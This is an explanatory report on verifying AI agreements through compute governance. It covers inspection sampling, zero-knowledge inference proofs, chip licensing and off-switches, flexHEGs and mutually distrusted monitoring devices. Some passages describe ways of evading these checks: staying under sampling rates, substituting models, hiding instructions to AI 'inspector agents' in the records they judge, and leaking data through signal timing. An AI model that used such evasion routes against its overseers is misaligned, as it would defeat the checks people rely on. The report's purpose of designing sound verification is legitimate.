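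Even 0.028% of 17 billion requests is almost 5 million, so a cheat could ask for help with a great many weapon designs within that margin. Sampling is better at catching violations that continue. If 100,000 requests a day broke the rule, the checks would have about a 6% chance of finding one on a given day, but about 85% over 30 days. Someone who needed only a dozen forbidden answers would almost certainly go undetected.

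The calculation also depends on three assumptions:

- **Honest capture.** The records must cover all the work. A request that bypassed the tap can never come up in the sample.
- **Random choice.** The prover must not be able to predict or influence which requests the verifier will pick, and must commit to its records before the choice.
- **Checks that never miss.** If a check spots only half of the violations it examines, the limit doubles to 6/*n*.

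The formula counts requests, not computation. A secret training run might appear in the records as a few very large jobs, which a sample of requests would probably miss. A verifier looking for training should therefore sample records in proportion to the chip time each one represents. Shavit's protocol does something close to this by sampling chips, which is why 60 inspections can be enough to catch a run that occupies thousands of chips.

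### Zero-knowledge proofs and their cost

Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for a closed environment. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each sampled request, it then proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and produce the given reply from the prompt. The proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond what the prompt and reply already imply.

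In simplified form, the prover first commits to all the intermediate numbers in the computation. Equations link each number to the ones before it. The prover combines these equations into a polynomial that equals zero everywhere only if every equation holds, and the verifier tests it at a random point. A polynomial of degree 100 that isn't zero everywhere can be zero at no more than 100 points. If the verifier chooses from 2<sup>124</sup> possible points, a false claim has practically no chance of passing. Random numbers mixed into the proof hide the intermediate values.

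These equations use whole numbers, while AI models normally use rounded decimals. The developer therefore has to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and serve that version to users, or the proof will describe a different computation from the one that produced users' outputs. In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), the converted version of a 32-billion-weight model had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The converted versions of two other models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests.

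Solberg's system took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor to prove the 32-billion-weight model's work on 4,096 tokens, at a cost of 6.4 cents. Its proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. Each proof also reveals a little about the model, so the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would together leak secret weights. In Cankaya's example, 100 chips running this system would produce that many in about five hours. Solberg therefore recommends the system for models whose weights are already public.

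Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a provable inference prototype that keeps the model's weights secret, and suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. FlashProve works on a model with about 400 billion weights, of which each token uses about 16 billion. It handles 1,024 tokens at a time, at about 111 tokens a second on one H100.

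However, Solberg points out that each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. If an operator secretly substituted a cheaper model that chose the same token 80% of the time, the check would miss the substitution 80% of the time. A reply the operator cut short would also pass as a valid shorter reply.

The newer systems would considerably improve the result in Cankaya's example. The table below keeps the 100 checking chips and the 17 billion daily requests and assumes that no check misses a violation. The comparison is rough because the systems ran on different chips, models and text lengths.

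| Method | Chip time per check | Checks a day on 100 chips | Violating share ruled out above | Requests that could still slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 803 s | 10,800 | 0.028% | 4.7 million |
| Solberg's system (not zero-knowledge) | 92.5 s | 93,400 | 0.0032% | 550,000 |
| FlashProve (one token per check) | 9.2 s | 937,000 | 0.00032% | 54,000 |
| Plain re-execution | About 1 s | 8.5 million | 0.000035% | 6,000 |

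Plain re-execution is the cheapest because it only repeats the original work. The one-second figure comes from dividing 17 billion requests among 200,000 chips, and it assumes the closed environment would work as efficiently as the main fleet. In practice the closed environment would be slower, since three computers would repeat each request and might have to emulate the original chips. Re-execution should still allow many more checks for the same money. Zero-knowledge proofs are worth the extra cost mainly if the two sides can't agree on a safe closed environment.

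Proving a whole training run is still far from practical. For a model with 13 billion weights, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds to prove the parts of the work it covers for 512 tokens. At that rate, one prover would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion tokens of training data, so here too a verifier would have to rely on samples. Special-purpose hardware might make proofs faster, but of the 20 accelerator designs reviewed in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), only three came with tests on machine-learning models, none of them language models.

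### Whether the computation was allowed

A valid proof shows that a particular model produced a particular reply, but not whether the rules allowed that reply. A computer can check some rules exactly, for example by comparing the hash of a model's weights with a list of approved models, or by adding up the FLOP in a training transcript. But a rule against helping people build weapons requires someone to decide what counts as help.

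According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to detect is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Every computation is as declared, so re-execution finds nothing wrong. Something inside the closed environment has to read and judge the text. The draft suggests "inspector agents", AI models that examine the sampled records and return a verdict. One design limits them to four answers: true, false, unsure or error. This limits what the answers can reveal, but someone cheating could hide instructions to the inspector in the text it reads.

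Mistakes would also be a problem. If an inspector model wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, the 10,800 daily checks in Cankaya's example would produce about 11 false alarms a day. To resolve them, investigators might have to look at innocent customers' private requests. A zero-knowledge proof could show that a given inspector model had cleared a hidden request, but not that the model was right to clear it.

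Rules that require safety tests raise a similar difficulty. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could test a declared model with secret questions in a protected environment and learn only whether it passed. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder for the developer to prepare the model for them. But a pass is good evidence of safety only if the questions cover the dangerous abilities.

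Cankaya would let verifiers re-examine old records as their software improves, so a prover that cheated would have to fool future verifiers as well as present ones. The prover would then have to store customers' readable requests for longer or be able to reproduce them, and many customers would probably object.

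## Could the hardware enforce the rules itself?

When hardware only reports a breach, someone must still decide how to respond. A rule built into the hardware could block a forbidden job before it ran, leaving fewer breaches to investigate. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue that this would help where deterrence fails, for example against terrorists who don't care about punishment or states powerful enough to resist it.

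The simplest version, which stops a chip when its licence runs out, could probably work on some chips that data centres already own. More selective versions exist only as designs and simulations. All of them would give someone a degree of control over other people's computers.

### A chip that needs a licence

Offline licensing works like a prepaid electricity meter. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update.

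1. The owner sends the regulator the identity numbers of its chips. The chips don't need an internet connection, so the owner could do this by email.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence for each chip with its secret key. The licence contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work.
3. The chip checks the signature and the identity number. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so the owner can't use a licence twice.
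4. The chip records the licence number in protected memory and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip looks for another licence and stops if it finds none.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, the licence would last just under a week.

The design uses licences that expire because the owner controls what data reach the chip and could block a command to stop. Blocking a new licence would only make the chip stop sooner.

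If a company had to stop using its AI chips after failing a safety audit, the regulator could enforce this by withholding the next batch of weekly licences. The chips would then stop within about a week of continuous use. However, the same licences couldn't enforce a rule that lets the company run a chatbot but not train a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The meter counts cycles the same way for both jobs, so an allowance small enough to prevent the training could also stop the chatbot.

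Short licences let a regulator stop chips quickly, but they use up the protected memory faster. Petrie expects a chip to have perhaps tens or hundreds of spare bits in this one-way memory, which is made of tiny fuses. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years with weekly licences and more than eight years with monthly ones. Owners might also stockpile licences, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

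Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 already has the necessary security features, although Petrie couldn't tell how much protected memory was free. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. The firmware wouldn't stop someone from physically tampering with the chip, but such tampering might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

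In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposes a hardware version, with thousands of small licence-checking circuits spread across the chip. Each controls a piece of logic that the chip needs. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, according to Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Ten thousand of them would therefore add about 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion. However, a flaw in one circuit could stop a lawful user's chip.

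An expired licence could also slow a chip down instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which the chip would fall back to 1% of its normal performance. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested more selective limits on a simulated Nvidia A100. Cutting the chip's L2 cache, a fast store for data it uses often, to an eighth of its size made it process prompts about 80% more slowly but had almost no effect on how fast it wrote replies. Adding delay to the cache slowed the writing of replies but had almost no effect on prompt processing. Such limits would let a regulator respond in proportion to a threat, but someone would still have to detect the threat and trigger the limits.

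### Slow links between groups of chips

Bandwidth limits would hinder large training runs, which need constant exchanges between chips, much more than inference. They would work as follows:

1. The manufacturer assigns each chip to a fixed group, called a pod.
2. Chips in the same pod exchange data at full speed.
3. The hardware holds traffic leaving the pod to a much lower speed. Ansari mentions a proposal for a limit of 1 gigabyte a second, which came out of a BIS request for comment.

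*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a more flexible version, in which the authorities could adjust the number of connected chips or the bandwidth between them to match the owner's permissions.

In an invented example, each pod has 64 chips and can send 1 gigabyte a second to the outside. The pods are jointly training a model with a trillion weights, and each update is two terabytes. If they exchange a full update after every training step, each exchange takes at least 2,000 seconds. Over 100,000 steps, the exchanges alone would take more than six years. With links of 100 gigabytes a second, they would take about 23 days. But a reply of 1,000 words is only about 6 kilobytes, so even a link of 1 gigabyte a second could carry more than 150,000 replies a second.

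The limit could therefore enforce a rule against training on more than 64 fully connected chips without permission, but not a ban on running a stolen model, because the model might fit inside one pod.

New training methods could defeat the limit. If the pods in the example exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, the exchanges would take less than five days in total. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are much smaller than frontier models, so this doesn't prove the limit would fail at the frontier. Ansari found no published analysis of what limit would block frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing, and rates the chip-level version as speculative.

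### A second processor that applies the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, could apply more detailed rules. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would sit in a tamper-resistant enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that handles all data going in and out. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the three-part study that sets out the idea.

To enforce a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on a training run, for example, the system would work like this:

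1. The governments in charge agree on the rule and sign the software that applies it.
2. During training, each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its chip's results, recording how much computation went into them.
3. When other chips build on those results, their guarantee processors add to the total, taking care not to count any work twice.
4. If the next operation would take the total above the limit, the guarantee processor blocks it.

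If three groups of chips have contributed 4, 3 and 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the receipts add up to 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Another job of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> would exceed the limit, so the chips wouldn't run it. Outsiders would only need to learn that the run stayed within the limit.

If someone tried to open the enclosure, a system would erase the secret keys and could permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system independent of the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor could also require regular software updates, for instance every three months, and block the chip if the owner didn't install them.

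A flexHEG couldn't enforce a rule against using AI for cyberattacks. Searching a program for security flaws involves the same computation whether the user plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the hardware with inspections, intelligence gathering and rewards for whistleblowers.

Enforcement is optional in this design. Owners could use the guarantee processor only to prove claims about their work, or they could bind their own chips to a rule for a fixed period and let others verify this. Even a rule that several governments controlled jointly wouldn't be permanent, since a state able to make AI chips could make them without the mechanism.

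### Is control over someone else's chips light-touch?

Enforcement by the hardware itself can reveal little to regulators and needs few inspection visits. A basic licence request might contain only the owner's name and a list of chip numbers. But regulators could also ask where the chips are and what they are for. Any failure in the licensing system would also directly disrupt the owner's work.

An owner with 100,000 chips on monthly licences would need 1.2 million renewals a year. If one in 10,000 failed, a chip would stop about every three days, and each stoppage could hold up a training run. Spare licences would prevent most of these interruptions, but each spare would also let the owner keep working for another month after the regulator decided to stop the chips.

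A more serious concern is that a government might withhold licences to win a trade dispute or punish a political opponent. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, because many states would refuse to give anyone that much power over them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system would have "significant potential for abuse" and suggest requiring several major states to approve any rule.

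Joint approval makes abuse harder in one way and easier in another. Suppose that five governments each hold a signing key.

| Signatures needed for a licence | Keys a thief must steal to forge one | Governments that must refuse to block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring all five signatures protects best against forgery, but it lets any one government stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring three of the five is a reasonable compromise. An agreement between only the United States and China would have no such middle option. If one signature were enough, each country could license its own chips without the other's consent, but if both had to sign, either could stop the other's chips. Ansari found no prototype of joint approval and lists how to deal with an unresponsive government as an open question.

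Narrow rules would limit the damage. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips with expired licences could fall back on simple rules that always allow some safe work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes starting with three minimal rules, including one requiring chips to report regularly on whether they comply. Baker and colleagues suggest a version of offline licensing that would let the verifier see how chips are used but not block that use. This would remove much of the danger, but the hardware would then report on compliance rather than enforce the rules.

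Another reply is to publish the designs so that every party can examine them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also suggest that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor, with the device locking if the processors' outputs differed. That would make it harder for one side to hide a way around the rules, but either side might still lock the device by making its own processor give a different answer. Publishing the designs also wouldn't show whether the finished chips match them.

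Switching off the power wouldn't require anyone to trust a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a data centre could unplug its AI chips during an emergency, and that others could probably confirm this by checking its power use or using cameras. This wouldn't give any foreign government remote control of the chips, but it would depend on the owner's cooperation. Cutting power to the whole building would also stop any important non-AI work there.

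### China, Nvidia and the "kill switch"

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia had made the H20 specifically for China to comply with US export restrictions, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025). The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. According to TRT World, it also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and shutdown technology was already mature.

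Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors and gave no one a way to access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, which quotes the reply, adds that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia made a broader case against built-in kill switches, calling them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It noted that its processors are used in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and cited the Clipper Chip, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Nvidia accepts monitoring software that customers know about and control, but compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

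Nvidia's objection to secret controls doesn't apply to a licensing system that buyers know about and experts can inspect. But such a system would still have the single point of failure Nvidia warns about, because an attacker who disrupted renewals could stop many chips at once. Limiting the system to data-centre chips would protect cars and game consoles, but not a hospital that relied on a cloud service.

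The company has also restricted its own products before, limiting cryptocurrency mining on some of its processors in 2021. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler to build, because it wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another.

Nvidia's denial may be accurate and still fail to reassure Chinese buyers. If Petrie is right, a firmware update could add an off-switch to a chip that was sold without one. An owner could refuse the update, but might then miss security fixes or lose the warranty.

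By late 2026, Nvidia faced the opposite pressure in Washington. According to PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip* (2026), a scandal surrounding its chief executive had renewed debate over whether the United States was doing enough to keep advanced chips from China. The Chip Security Act would address this by detecting diversion rather than switching chips off.

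### Easier exports for more secure chips

Manufacturers have little commercial reason to add features that worry their customers. Conditional export controls would give them one by placing fewer restrictions on chips with approved security features. In January 2024, the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) described export enforcement as a promising early use for controls built into chips. By December, it was recommending conditional export licences as an incentive for companies to develop them.

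Burga proposed a detailed version in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. US rules at the time would have let each company in many countries import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Burga proposed cutting this limit to 200 in places with a high risk of smuggling, but keeping it at 1,700 for chips with a "High Security" certificate. At Burga's implied price of $25,000 a chip, certification would raise the amount a manufacturer could sell to one customer in those places without a licence from $5 million to $42.5 million a year.

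In 2016 BIS set a precedent by exempting sensitive data from normal export restrictions if the data met strict encryption standards, and the major US cloud companies now offer services that comply. Buyers may be less enthusiastic about an off-switch, because encryption protects their data while an off-switch lets someone else decide whether their hardware runs.

Under Burga's draft rules, a manufacturer could qualify with tamper-resistant location checks alone. Most would probably choose this cheaper option, so the policy might improve reporting more than enforcement. Burga also advises against using certification to allow exports to China or Russia, whose governments might be able to defeat the security features. The incentive would therefore apply mainly to sales in allied and neutral countries.

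The numbers in Burga's proposal are out of date because they came from a framework that the US government never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule has a licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries but exempts companies with American headquarters or parents if they meet reporting requirements. A similar exemption for chips with approved security features would apply Burga's idea to the current rules.

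### What exists in 2026

Companies already sell some of the components, but nobody has combined them into a working system for enforcing rules on AI.

| Mechanism | Stage |
|---|---|
| Signed firmware and attestation | Product, including on the H100 |
| Licences that unlock processor features | Product, sold by Intel for commercial purposes |
| Offline licensing for AI chips | Paper design |
| Off-switch circuits throughout a chip | Paper design |
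| Selective slowing of AI work | Simulation |
| Enforced bandwidth limits between pods | Proposal |
| FlexHEG enclosure and guarantee processor | Paper design, with some existing components |
| Joint approval by several governments | Proposal |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and colleagues hope that AI programming tools will make the software cheaper to maintain, but those tools won't replace the chips already in data centres. Firmware licensing could be added to some of those chips much sooner, but it would offer weaker protection against physical attacks.

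## Can rivals trust the devices that do the checking?

China's suspicions about Nvidia's H20 are hard to settle because nobody can see from the outside whether a chip contains a hidden control. A monitoring device in a rival's data centre raises the same problem for both sides. The verifier fears that the prover has altered the device to report compliance whatever the AI chips are doing. The prover fears that the verifier has built it to spy on or sabotage the data centre.

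In nuclear arms control, the prover "certifies" a device by making sure it won't leak secrets, and the verifier "authenticates" it by making sure its readings are true. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) points out that either task is fairly straightforward on its own. Doing both is harder, because each side wants to be the last to examine the equipment in private. If the prover goes last, it can tamper with the device while claiming to look for bugs. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls certification "a prime opportunity for tampering".

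### Why examining a chip doesn't settle the matter

A modern processor has billions of transistors, with features far too small to show up on an X-ray. To see them, a laboratory strips the chip one layer at a time and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. It compares the photographs with the declared layout, then reconstructs the circuit to check that the design itself contains nothing hidden. Baker and colleagues note that the semiconductor industry already uses such methods to investigate failures and patent disputes. But the process destroys the chip, so the laboratory can examine only a sample, not the chip that will do the monitoring.

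The inspection is also slow, since a chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues suggest taking 100 copies and stripping each one down to a different layer, so that the laboratory can photograph all the layers at once. At $30,000 a chip, the copies alone would cost $3 million. This method would find a flaw that all the copies share, but it might easily miss a change to only one copy, because the laboratory would see just one of that copy's layers.

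A matching layout doesn't prove that a chip hasn't been tampered with, either. Philippe and d'Errico (2020) warn in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* that hardware can be manipulated below the transistor level. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that scans of selected areas could find even some subtle alterations, but this is less reassuring when the opponent is a state that keeps its best methods secret.

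Testing a device before use is much easier but proves less, because a hidden function could stay dormant until it received a particular signal. Under New START, inspectors mostly confirmed that their neutron detectors responded to a known radioactive source. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* reports that they did little or no testing for software tampering. This may have been enough for a simple counter used mainly to confirm the absence of nuclear material. According to the paper, direct measurements of warheads will probably need stricter checks.

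Commercial security chips don't inspire much confidence. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module certified to a high security standard. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies for protecting data and verifying software. Products improve as people find their flaws, and iPhones have become much harder to break into since the early 2010s. But a manufacturer often can't repair a flaw in hardware it has already made. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, which is a good reason to put the monitor in a separate, cheaper device.

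### What thirty years of nuclear research produced

A treaty limiting the total number of nuclear warheads might require inspectors to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning how it worked. Measuring its radiation could confirm this but would also reveal design secrets. Since the late 1980s, researchers have worked on "information barriers", instruments that take the full measurement but show the inspector only a simple result, such as pass or fail.

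Several countries have built such devices. Yan and Glaser, in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, describe a Russian instrument that checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether it contained more than 2 kg, and whether the mix of plutonium isotopes was within an agreed limit. Its designers demonstrated it to Russian and American experts in 2009, using several kilograms of plutonium. American scientists had shown Russian officials a similar system in 2000, and a Chinese institute completed one in 2011.

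Instruments could make the radiation measurements needed to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons, but the two sides did not both trust them. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concluded that no viable system had won wide acceptance after almost thirty years of research. The host would have to trust a system enough to use it on secret objects, and the inspector would need high confidence in the result, which might mean being allowed to examine the instrument afterwards. No system had met both conditions at once. Kütt and Glaser blame a lack of trust in the electronics, which designers had often made more complicated than necessary, as in an American system from the 2000s that ran on Windows XP.

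Cankaya, who designed the low-trust system that combines network taps with re-execution, quotes a review that similarly found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

Researchers have since tried much simpler electronics. Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier using an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have mapped the whole circuit. It is also unlikely that anyone in the 1970s hid a weakness in the chip to cheat on a future warhead inspection. The computer could detect subtle differences between radioactive sources in two to three minutes.

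*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that uses no digital chips or software. It has about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, each large enough to examine individually. Sensitive signals pass through only 15 of them.

The instrument fires neutrons through an object. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of certain energies, and slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so arrival time indicates energy. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive during two agreed periods, one for neutrons that uranium-235 readily absorbs and one for neutrons that it does not. The inspector compares the ratio of the two counts with the ratio from a trusted reference object. A foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam prevents the inspector from working out the object's design from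 the counts.

In the test, highly enriched uranium gave a ratio of 0.372 and a fake made of depleted uranium gave 0.482, a difference of six times the measurement uncertainty. The result is clear, but it uses only the two days when the neutron source was stable, and the test objects were much simpler than a warhead. Kowitt and colleagues also leave open how the two sides would certify the parts, or authenticate the detector, cables and power supply around the circuit. They add that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another state.

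Neither instrument could monitor a data centre directly. The Apple IIe can register at most 20,000 events a second, far too few to follow the traffic on a single link between AI servers. Checking AI computations will require modern chips somewhere in the system. Designers can either try to make chips that both sides can trust or arrange the system so that neither side has to trust the other's chips.

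### One device that both sides trust

Baker and colleagues describe how rivals might build a monitor together. They would agree on a single design, keep it as simple as possible and publish it. Both sides would watch the factory make and assemble the devices, and would take random samples apart to compare them with the design. The finished monitors would go into tamper-evident enclosures, where interference leaves a trace, and inspectors would regularly examine some of these enclosures. The prover would limit how much data each monitor could send, and would often keep the monitor off the internet.

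The software would need the same treatment. People keep finding flaws in general-purpose operating systems such as Linux, which have millions of lines of code. A system that only had to check compliance with AI rules could be much smaller. Some open-source programs that isolate users of a shared computer from each other have only tens of thousands of lines, and researchers might be able to prove mathematically that a program of that size does what its designers intended. The two sides would also have to agree on who could approve updates. The manufacturer normally holds the cryptographic key for approving them, so the two sides would need a way to cancel that key if they didn't trust the manufacturer.

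Random selection helps with the question of who examines the device last. In the procedure MacArthur and colleagues propose, the two sides design the equipment together and the host certifies several copies. The inspectors then pick one copy to use and take at least one other home to dismantle. They can't examine the chosen copy in private, but the host couldn't have known which one they would choose. Both sides must guard the equipment from then on. MacArthur and colleagues admit that people often invoke random selection without understanding how it would work in practice.

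Kowitt and colleagues suggest a version in which the inspectors supply *n* copies. The host takes apart all but two, and the inspection uses those two interchangeably. They put the chance of an undetected malicious substitution at

*p* = 2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

By this formula, the chance that two altered copies are the two that survive is 10% with five copies, 2.2% with ten and 0.5% with twenty. If one altered copy were enough to steal a secret, its chance of surviving would be 2/*n*, or 20% with ten copies.

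The same difference matters at the scale of a data centre. In a hypothetical example, a site has 200,000 AI chips and 500 monitors, each covering 400 chips. Inspectors take apart 60 randomly chosen monitors over a year and always recognise an altered one. To hide work on 10,000 chips, the prover would have to alter 25 monitors, and the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. But if the verifier had turned a single monitor into a spying device, the prover would have only a 12% chance of finding it by taking apart 60.

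Sampling therefore works better for the verifier, who is looking for large-scale cheating, than for the prover, who may be unable to tolerate even one leak. The prover also needs a way to control what every monitor sends out.

### Separate devices that check each other

In Cankaya's low-trust design, each side brings its own computers, so the two sides don't need to trust the same electronics. The shared parts are simple optical components that both can inspect, such as the splitters that give both sides the same data. A one-way link has a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other, so data can't travel back.

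Suppose that the verifier wants to check one recorded answer from an AI model. Computers in a closed room at the data centre will repeat the work, and the two sides check each other along the way:

1. The verifier's request enters the room over a one-way link. The prover watches both ends of the link through splitters to confirm that no signal comes back.
2. The verifier's computer is a small, simple device that can't run a large AI model. It passes the model's input to a faster machine but holds back the answer that the prover recorded. A dishonest machine can't just copy the expected answer, because it doesn't know what that is.
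3. The small device compares the fast machine's result with the recorded answer and produces a short verdict, such as "match". A splitter gives the prover a copy, which should be identical to the verdict from the prover's own computer.
4. The prover's gateway converts the verdict from light into an electrical signal and back into new light. It can also change the timing. This removes any message that the verifier's device might have hidden in the colour or timing of the original signal.
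5. Another splitter sends a copy of the new signal back to the verifier's device, which confirms that the gateway hasn't changed the verdict.

Each side can detect tampering by the other, so neither has to prove that its own computer is trustworthy. If the verifier's computer added a customer's document to its verdict, the prover would see that the output was wrong. If the prover changed "no match" to "match" on the way out, the verifier's device would detect the change.

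Limiting the output protects large secrets better than small ones. At one bit a second, a hidden signal would take about 250,000 years to copy a model with a trillion one-byte weights, but only one second to leak whether a certain customer had used the data centre. The verifier's computers in the closed room handle model weights and customer data, so Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. But the room might need only three racks of equipment, which would make it easier to guard than the whole building.

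Cross-checking works only if the two sides' computers don't share a weakness. Cankaya proposes that the two sides use independent suppliers and share as little code as possible. That may be difficult for the fastest chips, since TSMC makes most of them. Running the comparison on a small, separate device helps, because it can use older or simpler chips.

The splitters also cover only the cables that both sides know about. Data could leave by radio or along power lines, so the building would need filters and jamming equipment. A state could also practise an attack on a private copy of the system until the attack worked reliably. Cankaya proposes combining several kinds of check, so that a cheat who wants to stay hidden has to defeat all of them every time. Combining checks wouldn't deter a state that was willing to break the agreement openly.

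Devices that copy network traffic already exist. Deutsche Börse used 60 of them to record traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. But the exchange wanted its devices to work, whereas a prover might want them to fail. Cankaya's complete system was still a working draft in 2026, with a list of open research questions and a request for experts to find its mistakes. For use between rivals in the next few years, it is more promising than a jointly trusted device because it avoids the problem that defeated the designers of information barriers. A jointly trusted device would be simpler to operate if engineers managed to build one.

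### Who has to be on site

Both designs still need people in or near the data centre. Cankaya expects that seals and sensors won't fully protect equipment against a highly capable state in the near future, so the low-trust design keeps the building under constant watch. Baker, in an earlier study of nuclear arms control, also concluded that checking the mechanisms built into AI chips would presumably require inspections.

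The table below combines the two designs. The last column is an estimate of what each job would expose.

| Stage | Who is present | What they do | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Observers from both sides, at the factory | Watch assembly and choose samples | The monitor's design, but nothing about the AI work |
| Installation | The verifier's technicians, with escorts from the prover | Fit the equipment and look for cables that bypass it | The layout of racks and cables, and roughly how many chips there are |
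| Daily operation | Guards whom both sides accept, or cameras | Watch the monitors and the edge of the protected area | Who comes and goes, and when equipment moves |
| Random sampling | Inspectors, with escorts | Examine seals and take parts to a laboratory | The condition of the sampled parts |
| Checking records | The verifier's operators, under the prover's supervision | Maintain the computers that repeat the work | The agreed verdicts, if the safeguards hold |

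The number of visits depends mostly on how much equipment the inspectors sample. Taking apart 60 monitors a year, as in the earlier example, would mean about five a month. The prover could reduce the disruption by keeping spares ready, and Cankaya suggests using optical parts that technicians can replace without shutting the system down.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for a cluster of computers outside the data centre. The verifier supplies and runs the machines, while the prover controls the room. The prover's staff block radio signals, check what appears on the screens and make sure nobody leaves with a storage device. Someone might still bribe a guard or an operator, but companies already run that risk in their own data centres.

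Light-touch verification reduces what a rival's inspectors learn more than it reduces their presence on site. An inspector who checks a seal doesn't need to read any code or customer data, but can still count racks, notice which halls have extra security and get to know the staff. Cankaya suggests that the prover could insist on inspection teams whose members have different backgrounds and watch one another.

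The expense and disruption of the visits may be acceptable. Baker roughly estimated that, if rules covered only the largest AI projects, the direct burden of inspections would be at or below what states already accept for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. But the estimate leaves out the risk of letting a rival's technicians into a building that also does military work, and neither design removes that risk.

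## Can hidden chips and data centres be found?

Even a device that both sides trust can't monitor a chip that the verifier doesn't know about. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, examine this problem in *How to Catch a GPU*. They divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks:

1. Stop monitored chips from breaking the rules. As a last resort, the authorities can cut the power to a monitored building.
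2. Bring every newly made chip under monitoring. As a last resort, the authorities can halt production at the few factories involved.
3. Find existing chips that nobody is monitoring. Here there is no last resort, because the authorities can't switch off chips they haven't found.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as compute thresholds fall, the third task, finding hidden clusters, will fail first. Their confidence in the other two depends heavily on the last resorts, which governments would be very reluctant to use, but their ranking is convincing. A lower threshold means more chips to monitor, though each chip is no harder to monitor than before. Hidden clusters do become harder to find, because inspectors must look for smaller ones, which leave fewer traces.

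### What satellites and electricity records can reveal

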